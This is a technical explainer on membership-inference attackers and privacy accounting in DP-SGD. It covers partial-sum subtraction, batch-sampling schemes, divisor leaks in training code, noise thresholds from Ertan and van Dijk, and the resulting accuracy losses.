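The attacker has the target record and the current model, so it can compute the target's clipped gradient v. The Gaussian noise is independent across coordinates, with the same standard deviation in each, so it has the same distribution in every direction. Along v, it is a single normal random variable with standard deviation σC. Perpendicular to v, the residual contains only noise, whether or not the target is in the batch, and that noise is independent of the noise along v. The attacker can therefore keep only the component along v without losing any information about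 the target.

Suppose v has the maximum length, C. The attacker divides the component along v by σC and calls the result x_j. Then

- x_j follows N(0, 1), the standard normal distribution, if the target is not in the batch;
- x_j follows N(1/σ, 1), the same distribution shifted by 1/σ, if it is.

This test gives the Gaussian trade-off curve with μ = 1/σ and no longer depends on the number of parameters.

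A shorter gradient gives a smaller shift. If v has length 0.2C and σ = 1, the shift is 0.2, and an attacker who accepts 1% false positives detects the record in that batch 1.7% of the time, compared with 9% at the full length C. Ertan and van Dijk assume the full length because a differential privacy guarantee has to cover the worst pair of datasets. They stress that this doesn't require any particular record's gradient to reach that length.

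### A worked example

In an example with a two-parameter model and C = σ = 1, a batch of four contains three known records and one slot that holds either the target or a ghost. Here it holds the target.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial gradient sum | Given to the attacker | (0.4, 0.3) |
| Target's clipped gradient | Computed from the record and the model | (0.6, 0.8), length 1 |
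| Noise | Unknown to the attacker | (0.5, −0.2) |
| Noisy sum | (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5, 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.2) | (1.5, 0.9) |
| Released average | Noisy sum ÷ 4 | (0.375, 0.225) |
| Residual | 4 × (0.375, 0.225) − (0.4, 0.3) | (1.1, 0.6) |
| Projection x | 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 1.14 |

The attacker now calculates how much more likely a value of 1.14 is if the target filled the slot than if the ghost did. For two normal distributions with means 1/σ and 0, this likelihood ratio is e^(x/σ − 1/(2σ²)). Here it is e^(1.14 − 0.5) = e^0.64, or about 1.9. An attacker who started at 50% would become about 65% sure that the target was there.

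If the slot had held a ghost and the noise had been the same, the released average would have been (0.225, 0.025), the residual (0.5, −0.2) and the projection 0.14. The likelihood ratio would have been 0.70, and the attacker's confidence would have fallen to 41%. The noise adds 0.14 to the projection in both cases, so the two projections differ by exactly 1, which is 1/σ.

Now suppose the attacker thinks the batch size is 3. Multiplying the released average by 3 gives (1.125, 0.675), and subtracting the partial sum leaves (0.725, 0.375). This miscount of one record removes most of the evidence, reducing the projection to 0.735, the likelihood ratio to 1.26 and the attacker's confidence to 56%.

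If the attacker miscounts the batch by k records, the residual is off by k times the released average. In a large batch that average may be small, but k can be large. With Poisson sampling and an expected batch size of 1,000, the actual size has a standard deviation of about 32. Suppose the training code divides by the actual size and the average gradient has a component of 0.05 in the target's direction. An attacker who is off by 32 then introduces an error of 1.6, which is more than the maximum shift of 1 that the target can cause.

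Skipping the subtraction also misleads the attacker. Four times the released average has a projection of 1.62 in the target's direction, of which the known records contribute 0.48. An attacker who attributed the whole 1.62 to the target or noise would calculate a likelihood ratio of 3.1 and be 75% sure that the target was included, but part of that confidence would come from the known records. A practical adversary is in a worse position, because the sum may include thousands of unknown gradients whose total it can't determine.

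### What each item is for

Which of these items a proof needs depends on the claim being proved. Ertan and van Dijk show that DP-SGD with too little noise cannot be very private by exhibiting a test that works, and that test needs only the residuals. If the attacker could learn more from, say, the batch sizes, the true leakage would be even greater and their conclusion would still hold. A proof that DP-SGD protects people must account for everything useful that the attacker holds, because any omission would make the guarantee false.

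| Item | What the attacker uses it for | Does Ertan and van Dijk's proof need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy update from every step | It contains the target's contribution, if there is one | Yes |
| Model at every step | Computing gradients | Yes, but the attacker can derive it from the updates |
| Batch size | Undoing the average | Only because their algorithm divides by the actual size |
| Partial gradient sum | Removing the other records | Yes, to form the residual |
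| The other records and their batches | Computing the partial sum | No, once the attacker has the sum |
| Target record | Finding the direction of its gradient | Yes |
| A target gradient of length C | Making the shift as large as possible, 1/σ | Yes, as an assumption about the data |
| The step that used the target | Ignoring all the other steps | No, and the attacker does not get it |

The last row has a large effect on the result. After an epoch of M steps under fixed-size shuffling, the attacker has M numbers, x_1 to x_M, at most one of them shifted. Each step is equally likely to be the one, so the likelihood ratio for the epoch is the average of the ratios for the individual steps:

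(1/M) · Σ e^(x_j/σ − 1/(2σ²)).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, comparing this ratio with a threshold gives the lowest possible false negative rate at a given false positive rate.

Suppose the batch in the example was the second of four, and the four projections were 0.20, 1.14, −0.50 and 0.60. The ratios are then 0.74, 1.90, 0.37 and 1.11, and their average is 1.03, so the attacker is 51% sure. If they had known in advance that the target could only be in the second batch, the same four updates would have made them 65% sure.

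van Dijk and Ertan arrive at the same M numbers and the same ratio for random allocation. To obtain their noise threshold for shuffling, Ertan and van Dijk use a cruder test that looks only at the largest of the M numbers.

### Attackers in earlier proofs

Van Dijk had worked for some years before these two papers on what exactly the attacker knows, and the earlier versions differ from the 2026 one. Van Dijk and Nguyen's attacker knows the target but has only, say, a 99% characterisation of the other records and a noisy estimate of how many there are. Under add/remove, an attacker who knew exactly how many records were used could tell whether the target was among them. Van Dijk and Nguyen therefore make the attacker uncertain about the size, assume that the size leaks very little, and analyse the two datasets as if they were equally large.

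Van Dijk and colleagues also describe the attacker's knowledge by the number of differing records in a step, which is 0 or 1 when there is one target. They distinguish two attackers by how much of this information each has.

The first, A₀, gets the number only for the analysis of a single step. With probability p the target is in the batch and the attacker faces the Gaussian test above. Otherwise there is nothing to detect. A test with false positive rate α then has a false negative rate of

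p · G_(1/σ)(α) + (1 − p)(1 − α).

With σ = 1, p = 1% and α = 1%, the attacker detects the target 1.08% of the time, barely better than guessing. The proof then composes the steps, each of which keeps the benefit of random sampling. According to van Dijk and colleagues, earlier analyses of DP-SGD, including the 2016 moments accountant, all assume this attacker.

The second, A₁, knows the number for every step of the run. With a single target, the attacker therefore knows which steps used it and can discard the rest. Under shuffling, this leaves one Gaussian test per epoch. Over E epochs, these tests combine to give μ = √E/σ, regardless of the dataset's size.

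A₁ has a much larger advantage than A₀, even with the same noise and number of passes through the data. Suppose training uses 50,000 records, batches of 128, 50 epochs and σ = 2, with σ scaled so that a step known to contain the target has μ = 1/σ. Against A₁, μ is about 3.5, and the best attack has an advantage of 0.92. For A₀, van Dijk and colleagues use an approximation for long runs from Dong, Roth and Su, which gives μ ≈ 0.22 and an advantage of 0.09.

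Van Dijk and colleagues introduced A₁ because it made the mathematics tractable, with simple formulas for shuffling, for groups of several differing records, and for variants of DP-SGD that clip a whole batch's gradient at once. In a March 2023 version of the paper, they called A₁ only a "slightly stronger" attacker. A later version opens with a disclaimer that assuming this attacker gives up much of the benefit of subsampling, that the resulting guarantees are "significantly weaker", and that the paper does not improve on existing results. They now offer it as an example of how hidden assumptions in proofs can cause surprises.

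Neither A₀ nor the worst-case adversary of 2026 knows which steps used the target. The 2026 adversary differs in that it explicitly receives the partial sums and batch sizes for every step.

The same reduction also works for attackers who want to learn something about the target other than whether it was used. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024) considers an attacker trying to infer an attribute of a record. The analysis replaces the attacker's view of the intermediate models with a more informative one. In this view, each step shows only the target's clipped gradient plus noise if the target is in the batch, which happens with probability L/N, and noise alone otherwise. An attacker who sees the intermediate models can do no better than one who has this view.

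Such an attacker compares the residual with several candidate gradients instead of with one gradient and zero. In the worked example, suppose the attacker knows that the record was in the batch but not which of two labels it had. One label would give a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) and the other (0.8, −0.6). The residual (1.1, 0.6) has a projection of 1.14 on the first gradient and 0.52 on the second. Both gradients have length 1, so the likelihood ratio is e^(1.14 − 0.52), or about 1.9 in favour of the first label.

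### The same subtraction in hyperparameter tuning

When developers try several learning rates or batch sizes and keep the best model, the choice itself can reveal something about the data. To measure how much, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used privacy audits in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*. These experiments attack a training procedure to find a lower limit on its privacy loss.

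Xiang and colleagues' strongest audit requires the strongest possible attack on each training run, which they build the same way as Ertan and van Dijk. The attacker knows which records other than the target went into each batch and subtracts their gradients. To this attacker, any two neighbouring datasets look like an empty dataset and a dataset containing only the target. Xiang and colleagues then rotate the coordinates so that the target's gradient lies along the first axis, which amounts to projecting onto that gradient.

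If every step uses the whole dataset, the test simplifies further. The target contributes to all T steps, and the average of the T projections contains everything the attacker can learn about its presence. After rescaling, the attacker has to distinguish N(0, 1) from N(√T/σ, 1), which agrees with the composition rule for Gaussian differential privacy. For random batches, Xiang and colleagues also take the average and scale the shift by the fraction of steps that used the target. This loses some information, because the best test gives extra weight to steps with unusually large projections, as the formula for an epoch does.

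Xiang and colleagues' less idealised audits give an idea of how much the subtraction helps the attacker. In these, the attacker measured how well each noisy sum lined up with the target's gradient, without subtracting the other records' gradients. The target was a canary, a record made for the test, whose gradient had the full length C along a single coordinate. They also rigged the selection to favour models that showed traces of the canary. When each run had a guarantee of ε = 4, the audits detected an ε of only 1.7 to 2.0 on three ordinary image datasets. When they trained on the canary alone, which is equivalent to a perfect subtraction, the same attack detected 4.3. This slightly exceeds the guarantee for a single run because choosing among the runs leaks a little extra. At ε = 1, the attack detected 0.5 to 1.1 on the ordinary datasets and 1.2 on the canary alone, so the other records'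 gradients had hidden less.

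## When does granting partial sums or batch sizes change the guarantee?

A privacy proof remains valid if it assumes an attacker who knows more than any real one would, because any limit on that attacker also applies to those who know less. But the extra knowledge can make the proof nearly useless. An attacker who learns which step used the target record gains far more than one who learns only the other records' gradients, so a guarantee against the first can be many times weaker. If the proof instead assumes the attacker lacks something that can be learned from the released updates, the guarantee is false. Whether partial sums and batch sizes are extra knowledge or can already be learned from the updates depends mostly on how the training code forms its batches.

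### Why the other records' gradients only add noise

In round j, someone who has nothing but the released sum sees

G_j = X_j + Δ_j g_j + Z_j,

where X_j is the partial sum, g_j is the target's clipped gradient, Δ_j is 1 if the target is in batch j and 0 otherwise, and Z_j is the noise. The strong adversary also has X_j and subtracts it, which leaves Y_j = Δ_j g_j + Z_j.

Van Dijk and Ertan compare these two attackers with a data-processing argument. Suppose the partial sums have the same distribution whether or not the target is in the data, and are independent of the target's batch, its gradients and the noise. The other records' gradients then act as extra noise for the outsider. The strong adversary could discard the real partial sums, draw new ones from the same distribution and add them to the Y's. The result would have exactly the distribution of what the outsider sees, under either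 dataset, so the strong adversary can run any test the outsider can, with the same error rates.

This ranks the two attackers at every false positive rate, as a privacy guarantee requires. Van Dijk and Ertan point out that comparing a single average, such as the mutual information between the data and the output, is not enough. One attacker can learn more on average while the other does better at the low false positive rates that matter most. The independence must also hold for all the partial sums jointly, because a list of sums can reveal the target's position even if no single sum does.

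Withholding the partial sums would not improve the guarantee, because the guarantee covers every dataset, including one in which all the other records have zero gradients. In that dataset the partial sums are zero, so the outsider already sees the residuals. For random allocation, van Dijk and Ertan cite a 2025 paper by Lynn Chua and colleagues on balls-and-bins sampling, which proves that this dataset reaches the bound exactly if the target's gradient has length C and the same direction in every round. The worst-case ε is therefore the same whether or not the attacker knows the partial sums. Records in a real dataset may well be better protected, but a proof that has to hold for all datasets can't assume that.

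The imitation trick works only if the gradients are fixed in advance. In real training, a target in the first batch changes the parameters, which slightly changes the gradients of all the other records in the second step. The later partial sums therefore depend on the target. Van Dijk and Ertan keep the argument as intuition and base their proof on a theorem from *Privacy Amplification by Random Allocation*, a 2025 paper by Vitaly Feldman and Moshe Shenfeld.

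The theorem supplies a dominating pair, meaning two distributions at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs on any two neighbouring datasets. Anyone who limits the attacker on that one pair has limited it on all of them. The proof has two parts:

1. Fix the earlier updates and the list of other records in batch j. The partial sum is then a constant, which shifts the output equally with and without the target. After division by C, detecting the target in that batch is at most as easy as telling N(1, σ²) from N(0, σ²).
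2. Combine the M rounds of an epoch. The dominating pair is M draws of pure noise against M draws of which one, in a random position, has mean 1. The gradients may depend on all the earlier updates.

Dividing by σ turns this into the test with M numbers that the strong adversary faces after isolating the target. If the code draws a new allocation for every epoch, the theorem applies to each epoch in turn and the results compose.

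Domination has to hold in both directions, because taking "absent" as the starting assumption gives a slightly different trade-off curve from taking "present". With two rounds and σ = 1, an attacker who accepts 10% false positives misses 69.3% of cases in one direction and 70.1% in the other. Domination also has to hold at every ε, including negative values, which are not reported as guarantees. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) explains that outputs which count against the target's presence still affect the total over many steps. Some accounting software finds the two datasets that are worst for a single step and assumes they are also worst over many steps. Lebeda and colleagues give a counterexample with Laplace noise, and show that analysing the addition and removal of a record separately avoids the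 problem.

### Poisson sampling and random allocation

Random allocation assigns each record to a batch independently of the others. Knowing the other records' batches therefore reveals nothing about the target's, so it is safe to give the attacker the partial sums in a proof. But van Dijk and Ertan withhold the batch sizes because these count the target.

Under zero-out, a ghost record counts toward the batch size just as a real one does, so the sizes alone can't reveal whether the target is real, but the attacker can use them to estimate which batch holds it. Suppose 10,000 records go into 1,000 batches, averaging ten each. Given the sizes, the chance that the target is in a given batch equals that batch's share of all the records, so a batch of 20 is twice as likely to hold it as a batch of ten. Weighting the rounds this way raises the attacker's advantage by only about 5% of its value.

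The danger comes from giving the attacker both the batch sizes and the partial sums. If all the other records have the same nonzero gradient, the attacker can use the partial sum to count how many of them are in the batch. If the batch size is one larger than that count, the batch must contain the target.

With σ = 1 and 1,000 rounds, an attacker who knows the round faces a single Gaussian test and can reach an advantage of 0.38. If the round stays hidden, the greatest advantage is approximately

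μ/√(2π), where μ = √((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(M − 1)).

This comes to 0.017, less than a twentieth as much. The formula is meant for large M. Van Dijk and Ertan found that it was within 0.02% of the exact value in runs with tens of thousands of rounds or more, but 76% too high with only two rounds. Over ten epochs the gap remains wide, at about 0.89 against 0.05, using their large-M approximation for the hidden case.

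A guarantee for random allocation therefore depends on keeping the batch sizes secret. Ertan and van Dijk give their attacker the batch sizes, which is harmless when those sizes are fixed. In a system that uses random allocation, a training log that lists each batch's size could undo most of the protection that the proof establishes.

Under Poisson sampling, too, revealing the partial sums doesn't weaken the guarantee, because each record is included independently of the others. The worst dataset again has zeros for all the other gradients. Revealing the actual batch size does weaken the guarantee, because a Poisson batch of known size is just a random set of that many records, and the analysis becomes that of fixed-size sampling. Van Dijk and Nguyen found that random batch sizes halve the noise needed, but only if the attacker does not learn the actual size. They thought it reasonable to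 assume that a noisy update reveals little about the size when the batch and the dataset are large. The dominating pair for Poisson sampling makes that assumption unnecessary, because it accounts for everything the noisy sums reveal, including any information about the size.

### Fixed-size batches

With fixed-size shuffling, by contrast, the batch sizes are constants that anyone may know, but the partial sums can reveal which batch contains the target. Take six records in two batches of three, with C = 1, and suppose the five known records all have a gradient of −1 along some direction. A batch of three known records has a partial sum of −3, while the target's batch has only two known records and a partial sum of −2. The attacker can therefore identify the target's batch and ignore the other. The same would happen with 1,000 batches, so shuffling would give no protection beyond the noise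 in one step.

Van Dijk and Ertan show that withholding the partial sums and reusing the test for random allocation does not fix the problem either. In their example, the attacker sees only the released sums. The five known records still have gradients of −1, and the real target has a gradient of +1.

| Sixth record | Sum of the batch without it | Sum of the batch with it | The two sums after adding 3 |
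|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | −3 | −2 | 0 and 1 |
| Real target | −3 | −1 | 0 and 2 |

Noise is then added to these sums. Because the attacker knows the five records, they can add 3 to each noisy sum, and must then distinguish a shift of 1 in an unknown batch from a shift of 2 in an unknown batch. Under random allocation, the worst case is distinguishing no shift from a shift of 1. The shifts differ by 1 in both cases, but shuffling makes the attacker's task easier because even the ghost's batch tends to stand out.

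To prove this, van Dijk and Ertan use the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the likelihood ratio when the target is absent. A dominating pair's divergence must be at least as large as that of any pair it dominates, because the divergence is an integral over the pair's δ at every ε. With two rounds and σ = 1, the likelihood ratio for random allocation is the average of two independent quantities, each with variance e − 1, so the divergence is (e − 1)/2, or 0.86. For the shuffled example it is 1.59. The random-allocation pair therefore doesn't dominate the shuffled pair, and a guarantee for shuffling computed from it could be false.

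Two rounds is unrealistic, but the failure persists at any fixed σ once M is large enough. As M grows, M times the divergence approaches e^(1/σ²) − 1 for random allocation and e^(4/σ²) + e^(1/σ²) − 2e^(2/σ²) for the shuffled example.

| σ | Random allocation | Shuffled example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 42.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 1.2 |

The ratio of 25 shows that the two schemes differ sharply at low noise, though they behave alike at high noise. It does not mean that an attacker does 25 times better, because rare and extreme outputs dominate this measure when the noise is low.

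Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) had arrived at the same pair of distributions in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*. They conjectured that it is the worst case for shuffling but did not prove it. They did prove that shuffling is never less private than processing the data in a fixed order. With a fixed order, the attacker knows which round uses the target record, and one epoch satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/σ under zero-out. A developer who shuffles can always use that figure, though it ignores any privacy the shuffling adds.

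Some software draws a new random batch of fixed size at every step instead of dividing up a permuted dataset. Lebeda and colleagues prove that this needs twice as much noise as Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. A record that enters a fixed-size batch replaces another one, so in the worst case a gradient of +C replaces one of −C and the sum moves by 2C. At some realistic DP-SGD settings, Poisson sampling gives ε ≈ 1 and fixed-size sampling gives ε > 10. The gap can be this large because random sampling adds much less privacy when the noise is low, so halving the effective noise can increase ε by far more than a factor of two.

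The table shows what a proof can give the attacker under each scheme without weakening the guarantee.

| How the code forms batches | Partial sums | Actual batch sizes | Other records' gradients in the worst known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | Safe to give | Not safe | All zero |
| Random allocation | Safe to give | Not safe | All zero |
| Fixed-size shuffling | Not safe | Safe, because constant | All opposite to the target's |
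| New fixed-size batch at each step | Not safe | Safe, because constant | All opposite to the target's |

### Why an impossibility result can grant both

Ertan and van Dijk analyse fixed-size shuffling and give their attacker the partial sums, although these can identify the target's round. Their lower bound on leakage still holds, because an attacker who used that information would do at least as well as their test.

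The attack doesn't depend on the partial sums either. A guarantee has to cover datasets where all the other gradients are zero. On such a dataset, the residual is the released average multiplied by a known constant, so an attacker with only the updates and the target record can run the same test. The limit therefore applies to the algorithm even if nobody ever obtains a partial sum.

### Shuffled code with Poisson accounting

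Chua and colleagues measured how misleading it can be to train on shuffled batches but report the ε for Poisson sampling. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶, they compared an upper bound on ε for Poisson sampling with a lower bound for shuffling.

| σ | Poisson sampling: ε is below | Shuffling: ε is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 10.994 |
| 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, under the reported guarantee, no outcome would be more than about 7 times as likely with the target as without it, apart from the δ term. The true factor is nearly 60,000. Processing the data in a fixed order gives ε ≈ 10.997, so shuffling barely improves the guarantee at this noise level. The lower bound comes from an explicit event in the released sums, so the attacker can exploit the difference without partial sums. Batches without the target help the attacker find the batch that has it, as in the example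 with six records.

At large enough values of ε, Poisson sampling has a larger δ than even a fixed order, because a record may by chance join several batches and leak a little information in each. Reporting the Poisson figure for shuffled training is therefore pessimistic at those values of ε, but it can be far too optimistic at the values of δ that people use.

The mismatch persists for practical reasons. Poisson sampling requires random access to the data, which is slow when the dataset doesn't fit in memory. Its batches also vary in size, but Google's TPU chips require inputs of fixed shape, and some software recompiles the program whenever the shape changes. Chua and colleagues name Opacus as one of the few libraries that offer Poisson sampling. TensorFlow Privacy includes a function for reminding users that their reported ε assumes Poisson sampling.

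Random allocation solves part of the problem. With σ fixed and many rounds, van Dijk and Ertan obtain a Gaussian guarantee with the same limiting μ as Poisson sampling. But the batches still vary in size, so the hardware difficulty remains.

### What the code divides by

Privacy proofs mostly concern the noisy sum, while training code usually releases an average. Dividing the sum by a fixed public number doesn't change the guarantee. But under add/remove adjacency, code that keeps the sampling rate q fixed and computes the expected batch size Nq from the data divides by a different number when the target is included.

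Wang and colleagues credit Lebeda and colleagues with spotting this problem and provide the analysis. A different divisor changes the scale of the noise in the released update. A change of one part in N is undetectable in a single coordinate, but the attacker gets a sample of the noise from each of the model's n parameters and can combine them to estimate its scale quite precisely. If the attacker can remove the other records' gradients, this evidence is roughly equivalent to a Gaussian test with μ = √(2n)/N at each step, in addition to what the target's gradient reveals.

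Two of the methods that Wang and colleagues examined use a model with 1,485,217 parameters. On a dataset of 60,000 images, this formula gives μ ≈ 0.029 and an advantage of 1.1% in a single step. The noisy-sum analysis gives an advantage of 0.02% at the settings they considered, σ = 10 and q = 0.005. After 200 steps, the advantages would be about 16% and 0.3%, respectively. Unlike the noisy-sum guarantee, this one weakens as the model gets larger.

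Wang and colleagues identify three divisors that depart from the noisy-sum model:

| Divisor | When it differs between add/remove neighbours | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected batch size, Nq | At every step | One part in N |
| Actual batch size | At steps that use the target | One part in the batch size |
| Expected batch size, rounded down | Only if one more record takes Nq to the next whole number | One part in the rounded size |

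Dividing by the actual batch size also undermines the secrecy that Poisson sampling and random allocation rely on. With 1.5 million parameters and a batch of about 1,000, an attacker who has the partial sum can estimate the batch size from the scale of the noise with a standard error of about 0.6 records, so the size is effectively public even if it is never logged. Chua and colleagues accordingly specify that DP-SGD with Poisson sampling divides by the expected size.

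Rounding the divisor down is usually harmless but occasionally much worse than not rounding. With q = 1/200, adding a record changes the rounded divisor for only one dataset size in every 200. Wang and colleagues chose such a case, where going from 140,199 to 140,200 records raises the divisor from 700 to 701. The same rough formula, with 700 in place of N, estimates the attacker's advantage in one step at 13% even for a small model of 26,010 parameters, and at 78% for the larger model. Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbours, so the rare bad size determines the guarantee.

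Opacus currently rounds down. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that this began in version 1.5, the version given earlier in this report. But their detailed table of versions lists it from version 1.0 onwards, and they treat version 1.0 as rounding down in their audit, so it more likely began in version 1.0.

Wang and colleagues also tested for the leak by running single training steps many times and guessing from the scale of the noise which dataset the code had used. They audited four published methods, DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage, on four or five images from standard datasets, with σ = 10 and 10,000 trials for each result. All four leaked more than the noisy-sum guarantee allows. In three of the audits, they used a version of Opacus that matched the method's description in its paper instead of the version its developers had used, so those results concern the published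 algorithms more than the published code.

A separate audit of the rounding in Opacus compared datasets of three and four records at q = 0.5. Opacus rounds the expected batch sizes of 1.5 and 2 to 1 and 2, so the divisor doubles and the noise in the average halves. Given this difference, it is unsurprising that the audit found a violation. Wang and colleagues also cite an audit by Cebere and colleagues, which found a leak of about ε = 2.5 on small datasets where Opacus reported about 1.2, but no such gap on large datasets.

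The experiments show that the mismatch exists but provide little evidence of its size in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too slow for large datasets and covers only single steps. Their theory for random batches also assumes that the attacker knows which records are in each batch, so a shortfall in the resulting guarantee shows only a potential violation. They prove an actual violation for q = 1, where every batch is the whole dataset. For division by Nq, the restriction to q = 1 is unnecessary. If all the other gradients are zero, the attacker can measure the noise without knowing anything about the batches, and the noise scale differs between the two datasets at any q.

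This attack detects whether the dataset has N records or N + 1. If the size is already public, the appropriate guarantee is one under zero-out or substitution, where both datasets have the same size and dividing by Nq does not weaken the guarantee. Lebeda and colleagues follow earlier work in treating the expected batch size as public.

If the size has to stay secret, the code can divide by a constant chosen without looking at the data, or, as Chua and colleagues note, leave the sum undivided and absorb the factor into the learning rate. Either change fixes the update, but the documentation can still reveal the size, because papers on private training routinely state both the expected batch size L and the sampling rate q, and L divided by q gives N.

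## What does guarding against this attacker cost in noise and accuracy?

Once an attacker can remove everything from an update except the noise and the target's gradient, only the noise protects the target. Most privacy analyses fix σ and calculate the guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk instead asked how small σ can be before the guarantee becomes nearly worthless. Their answer depends only on M, the number of batches in an epoch.

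### The noise threshold

For one epoch of fixed-size shuffling with M ≥ 2 rounds, at least one of these holds:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

Here κ is the greatest distance between the trade-off curve and the straight line of random guessing. It equals the attacker's greatest advantage divided by √2, so below the noise threshold some attacker has an advantage of at least ½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)). This bound is about 0.45 for M between 1,000 and 5,000 and approaches 0.5 as M grows. The theorem assumes that the target's gradient has the full length C and that the records divide evenly into M batches.

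The proof uses a crude attack. After the epoch, the attacker has M scores, each a standard normal variable. If the target is present, it adds 1/σ to one of them. The attacker looks only at the largest score and answers "present" if it exceeds 1/σ.

- If the target is present, its own score is equally likely to land above or below 1/σ, so the attacker detects it at least half the time.
- If the target is absent, a false positive requires one of M standard normal values to exceed 1/σ. Below the noise threshold, 1/σ is greater than √(2 ln M), and a single score gets that high with probability less than 1/(M√(4π ln M)). The chance that any of the M scores does so is therefore less than 1/√(4π ln M).

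When the target is present, noise in another round can also push the maximum above the threshold, and including those cases gives the theorem's figure. The quantity √(2 ln M) appears because the largest of M standard normal values is usually close to it and rarely much higher. An attacker can therefore detect a shift larger than that without knowing which round it is in.

ImageNet-1k has about 1.3 million labelled photographs, so a batch size of 256 gives roughly 5,000 rounds and a noise threshold of 0.24. At that noise level, the attacker answers "present" when a score exceeds 4.13, and finds the target about 54% of the time with about 9% false positives.

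More data helps very little. LAION-5B has 5.8 billion image-text pairs, about 4,500 times as many records, but at the same batch size the threshold only falls to 0.17.

Under Poisson sampling with q = 1/M, the threshold for σ is the same, but the lower bound on κ is multiplied by 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, because a record has a chance of about 1/e of never entering a batch during the epoch, which leaves nothing to detect. If the record enters once, the attacker faces the same M scores as under shuffling, and further appearances only help the attacker. The guaranteed advantage drops from about 0.45 to 0.28. The shuffling result also holds unchanged for random allocation, since each record again appears in exactly one random round.

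### Reaching the threshold is not enough

The theorem applies only when σ is below the threshold, which is 0.29 for 390 rounds. When σ is raised to 0.35, an attacker who looks at the largest score and picks the best cut-off still has an advantage of about 0.28.

The shortfall is much larger when measured in ε. Ertan and van Dijk calculated ε for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, with a batch size of 128, δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and σ set to the threshold. Using the accounting method that Chua and colleagues developed for shuffling, they found that ε was at least 19.5 after one epoch, 103.7 after ten and 219.2 after 25. They repeated the calculation for six datasets of up to 14 million records and a range of batch sizes, and ε stayed above 11 in every setting, even after a single epoch.

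The theorem alone shows only that ε must be at least about 1, which many developers would be happy to report. The two figures are compatible. An advantage of 0.45 is possible at ε ≈ 1, so a bound on the advantage can't force ε any higher. But ε at a tiny δ also depends on rare outputs that expose the target almost with certainty, and at low noise those outputs are common enough to raise ε.

A conventional guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 1.67, by the conversion in the first table of this report. If the batches come in a fixed order, one epoch needs σ = 1/1.67, or 0.60, and ten epochs need 1.9. Taking random batching into account can reduce these figures, particularly over many epochs. Still, for one epoch at this batch size, the noise needed for even a loose ε is roughly twice the threshold.

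### What the noise did to accuracy

Ertan and van Dijk also trained image and text classifiers with σ set to the threshold, and compared them with classifiers trained without clipping or noise. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with shuffled batches. The ε column shows their lower bounds for the same ten-epoch runs.

| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without privacy, 10 epochs | Accuracy at the threshold, 10 epochs | Loss in points | ε is at least |
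|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 80.1% | 40.4% | 39.7 | 103.7 |
| 256 | 0.31 | 68.6% | 50.0% | 18.6 | 94.1 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 70.5% | 59.8% | 10.7 | 84.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.36 | 60.4% | 56.7% | 3.7 | 74.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.40 | 53.7% | 47.6% | 6.1 | 63.7 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 45.9% | 38.3% | 7.6 | 53.0 |

In the first row, accuracy falls by half, and the resulting ε is far too large to count as protection. Poisson sampling gave almost the same accuracy, 40.5%.

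But the loss depends heavily on the batch size. Going from 128 to 512 raises σ by 14%, but the noise in the averaged gradient is proportional to σ divided by the batch size, so it falls by a factor of 3.5. The loss shrinks to about a quarter, and ε falls too. At 4,096 the main problem becomes too few updates, because ten epochs contain only 120 and even noiseless training doesn't get very far.

The experimental design probably makes the loss of accuracy look larger than it has to be. Ertan and van Dijk report tuning the optimiser settings without noise for each number of epochs, then keeping them fixed when they added noise, although noisy training often needs a different learning rate. Some results look like failed optimisation. A Vision Transformer with 85 million parameters reached 39.1% on CIFAR-10 after one epoch at batch size 128, but the 25-epoch run ended at 9.8%, which is chance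 level for ten classes. In practice, someone who could choose the length of training would have stopped earlier. There was also no run with clipping alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of clipping from that of noise. Ertan and van Dijk say they were not trying for the best possible accuracy, and their figures are best read as the effect of this noise on training that wasn't tuned for it.

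Other tasks lost less accuracy. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, a 40-million-parameter Transformer trained for 25 epochs with a batch size of 1,024 reached 87.8% accuracy with noise and 87.5% without.

### Do larger batches solve the problem?

At a fixed ε, larger batches help less than the table suggests, because σ must rise with the batch size. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) distinguishes two regimes. In long runs with σ above about 1, the required σ grows as the square root of the batch size B, so the noise in the averaged gradient falls only as 1/√B. In short runs with σ below about 1, the required σ hardly changes, so the noise falls almost as 1/B.

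The important quantity over a whole run is the accumulated noise, which *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) measures as σ√T, where T is the number of updates. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, σ√T falls from 18.1 at a batch size of 128 to 10.3 at 512. In a long run at fixed ε, the same increase in batch size would have doubled σ and left σ√T unchanged. The paper finds that tighter privacy widens the range of batch sizes over which σ√T is nearly flat, and so favours smaller batches than weaker privacy does. Much of the loss at batch size 128 therefore comes from the small batch, but the improvement at 512 partly reflects the weak privacy at both sizes.

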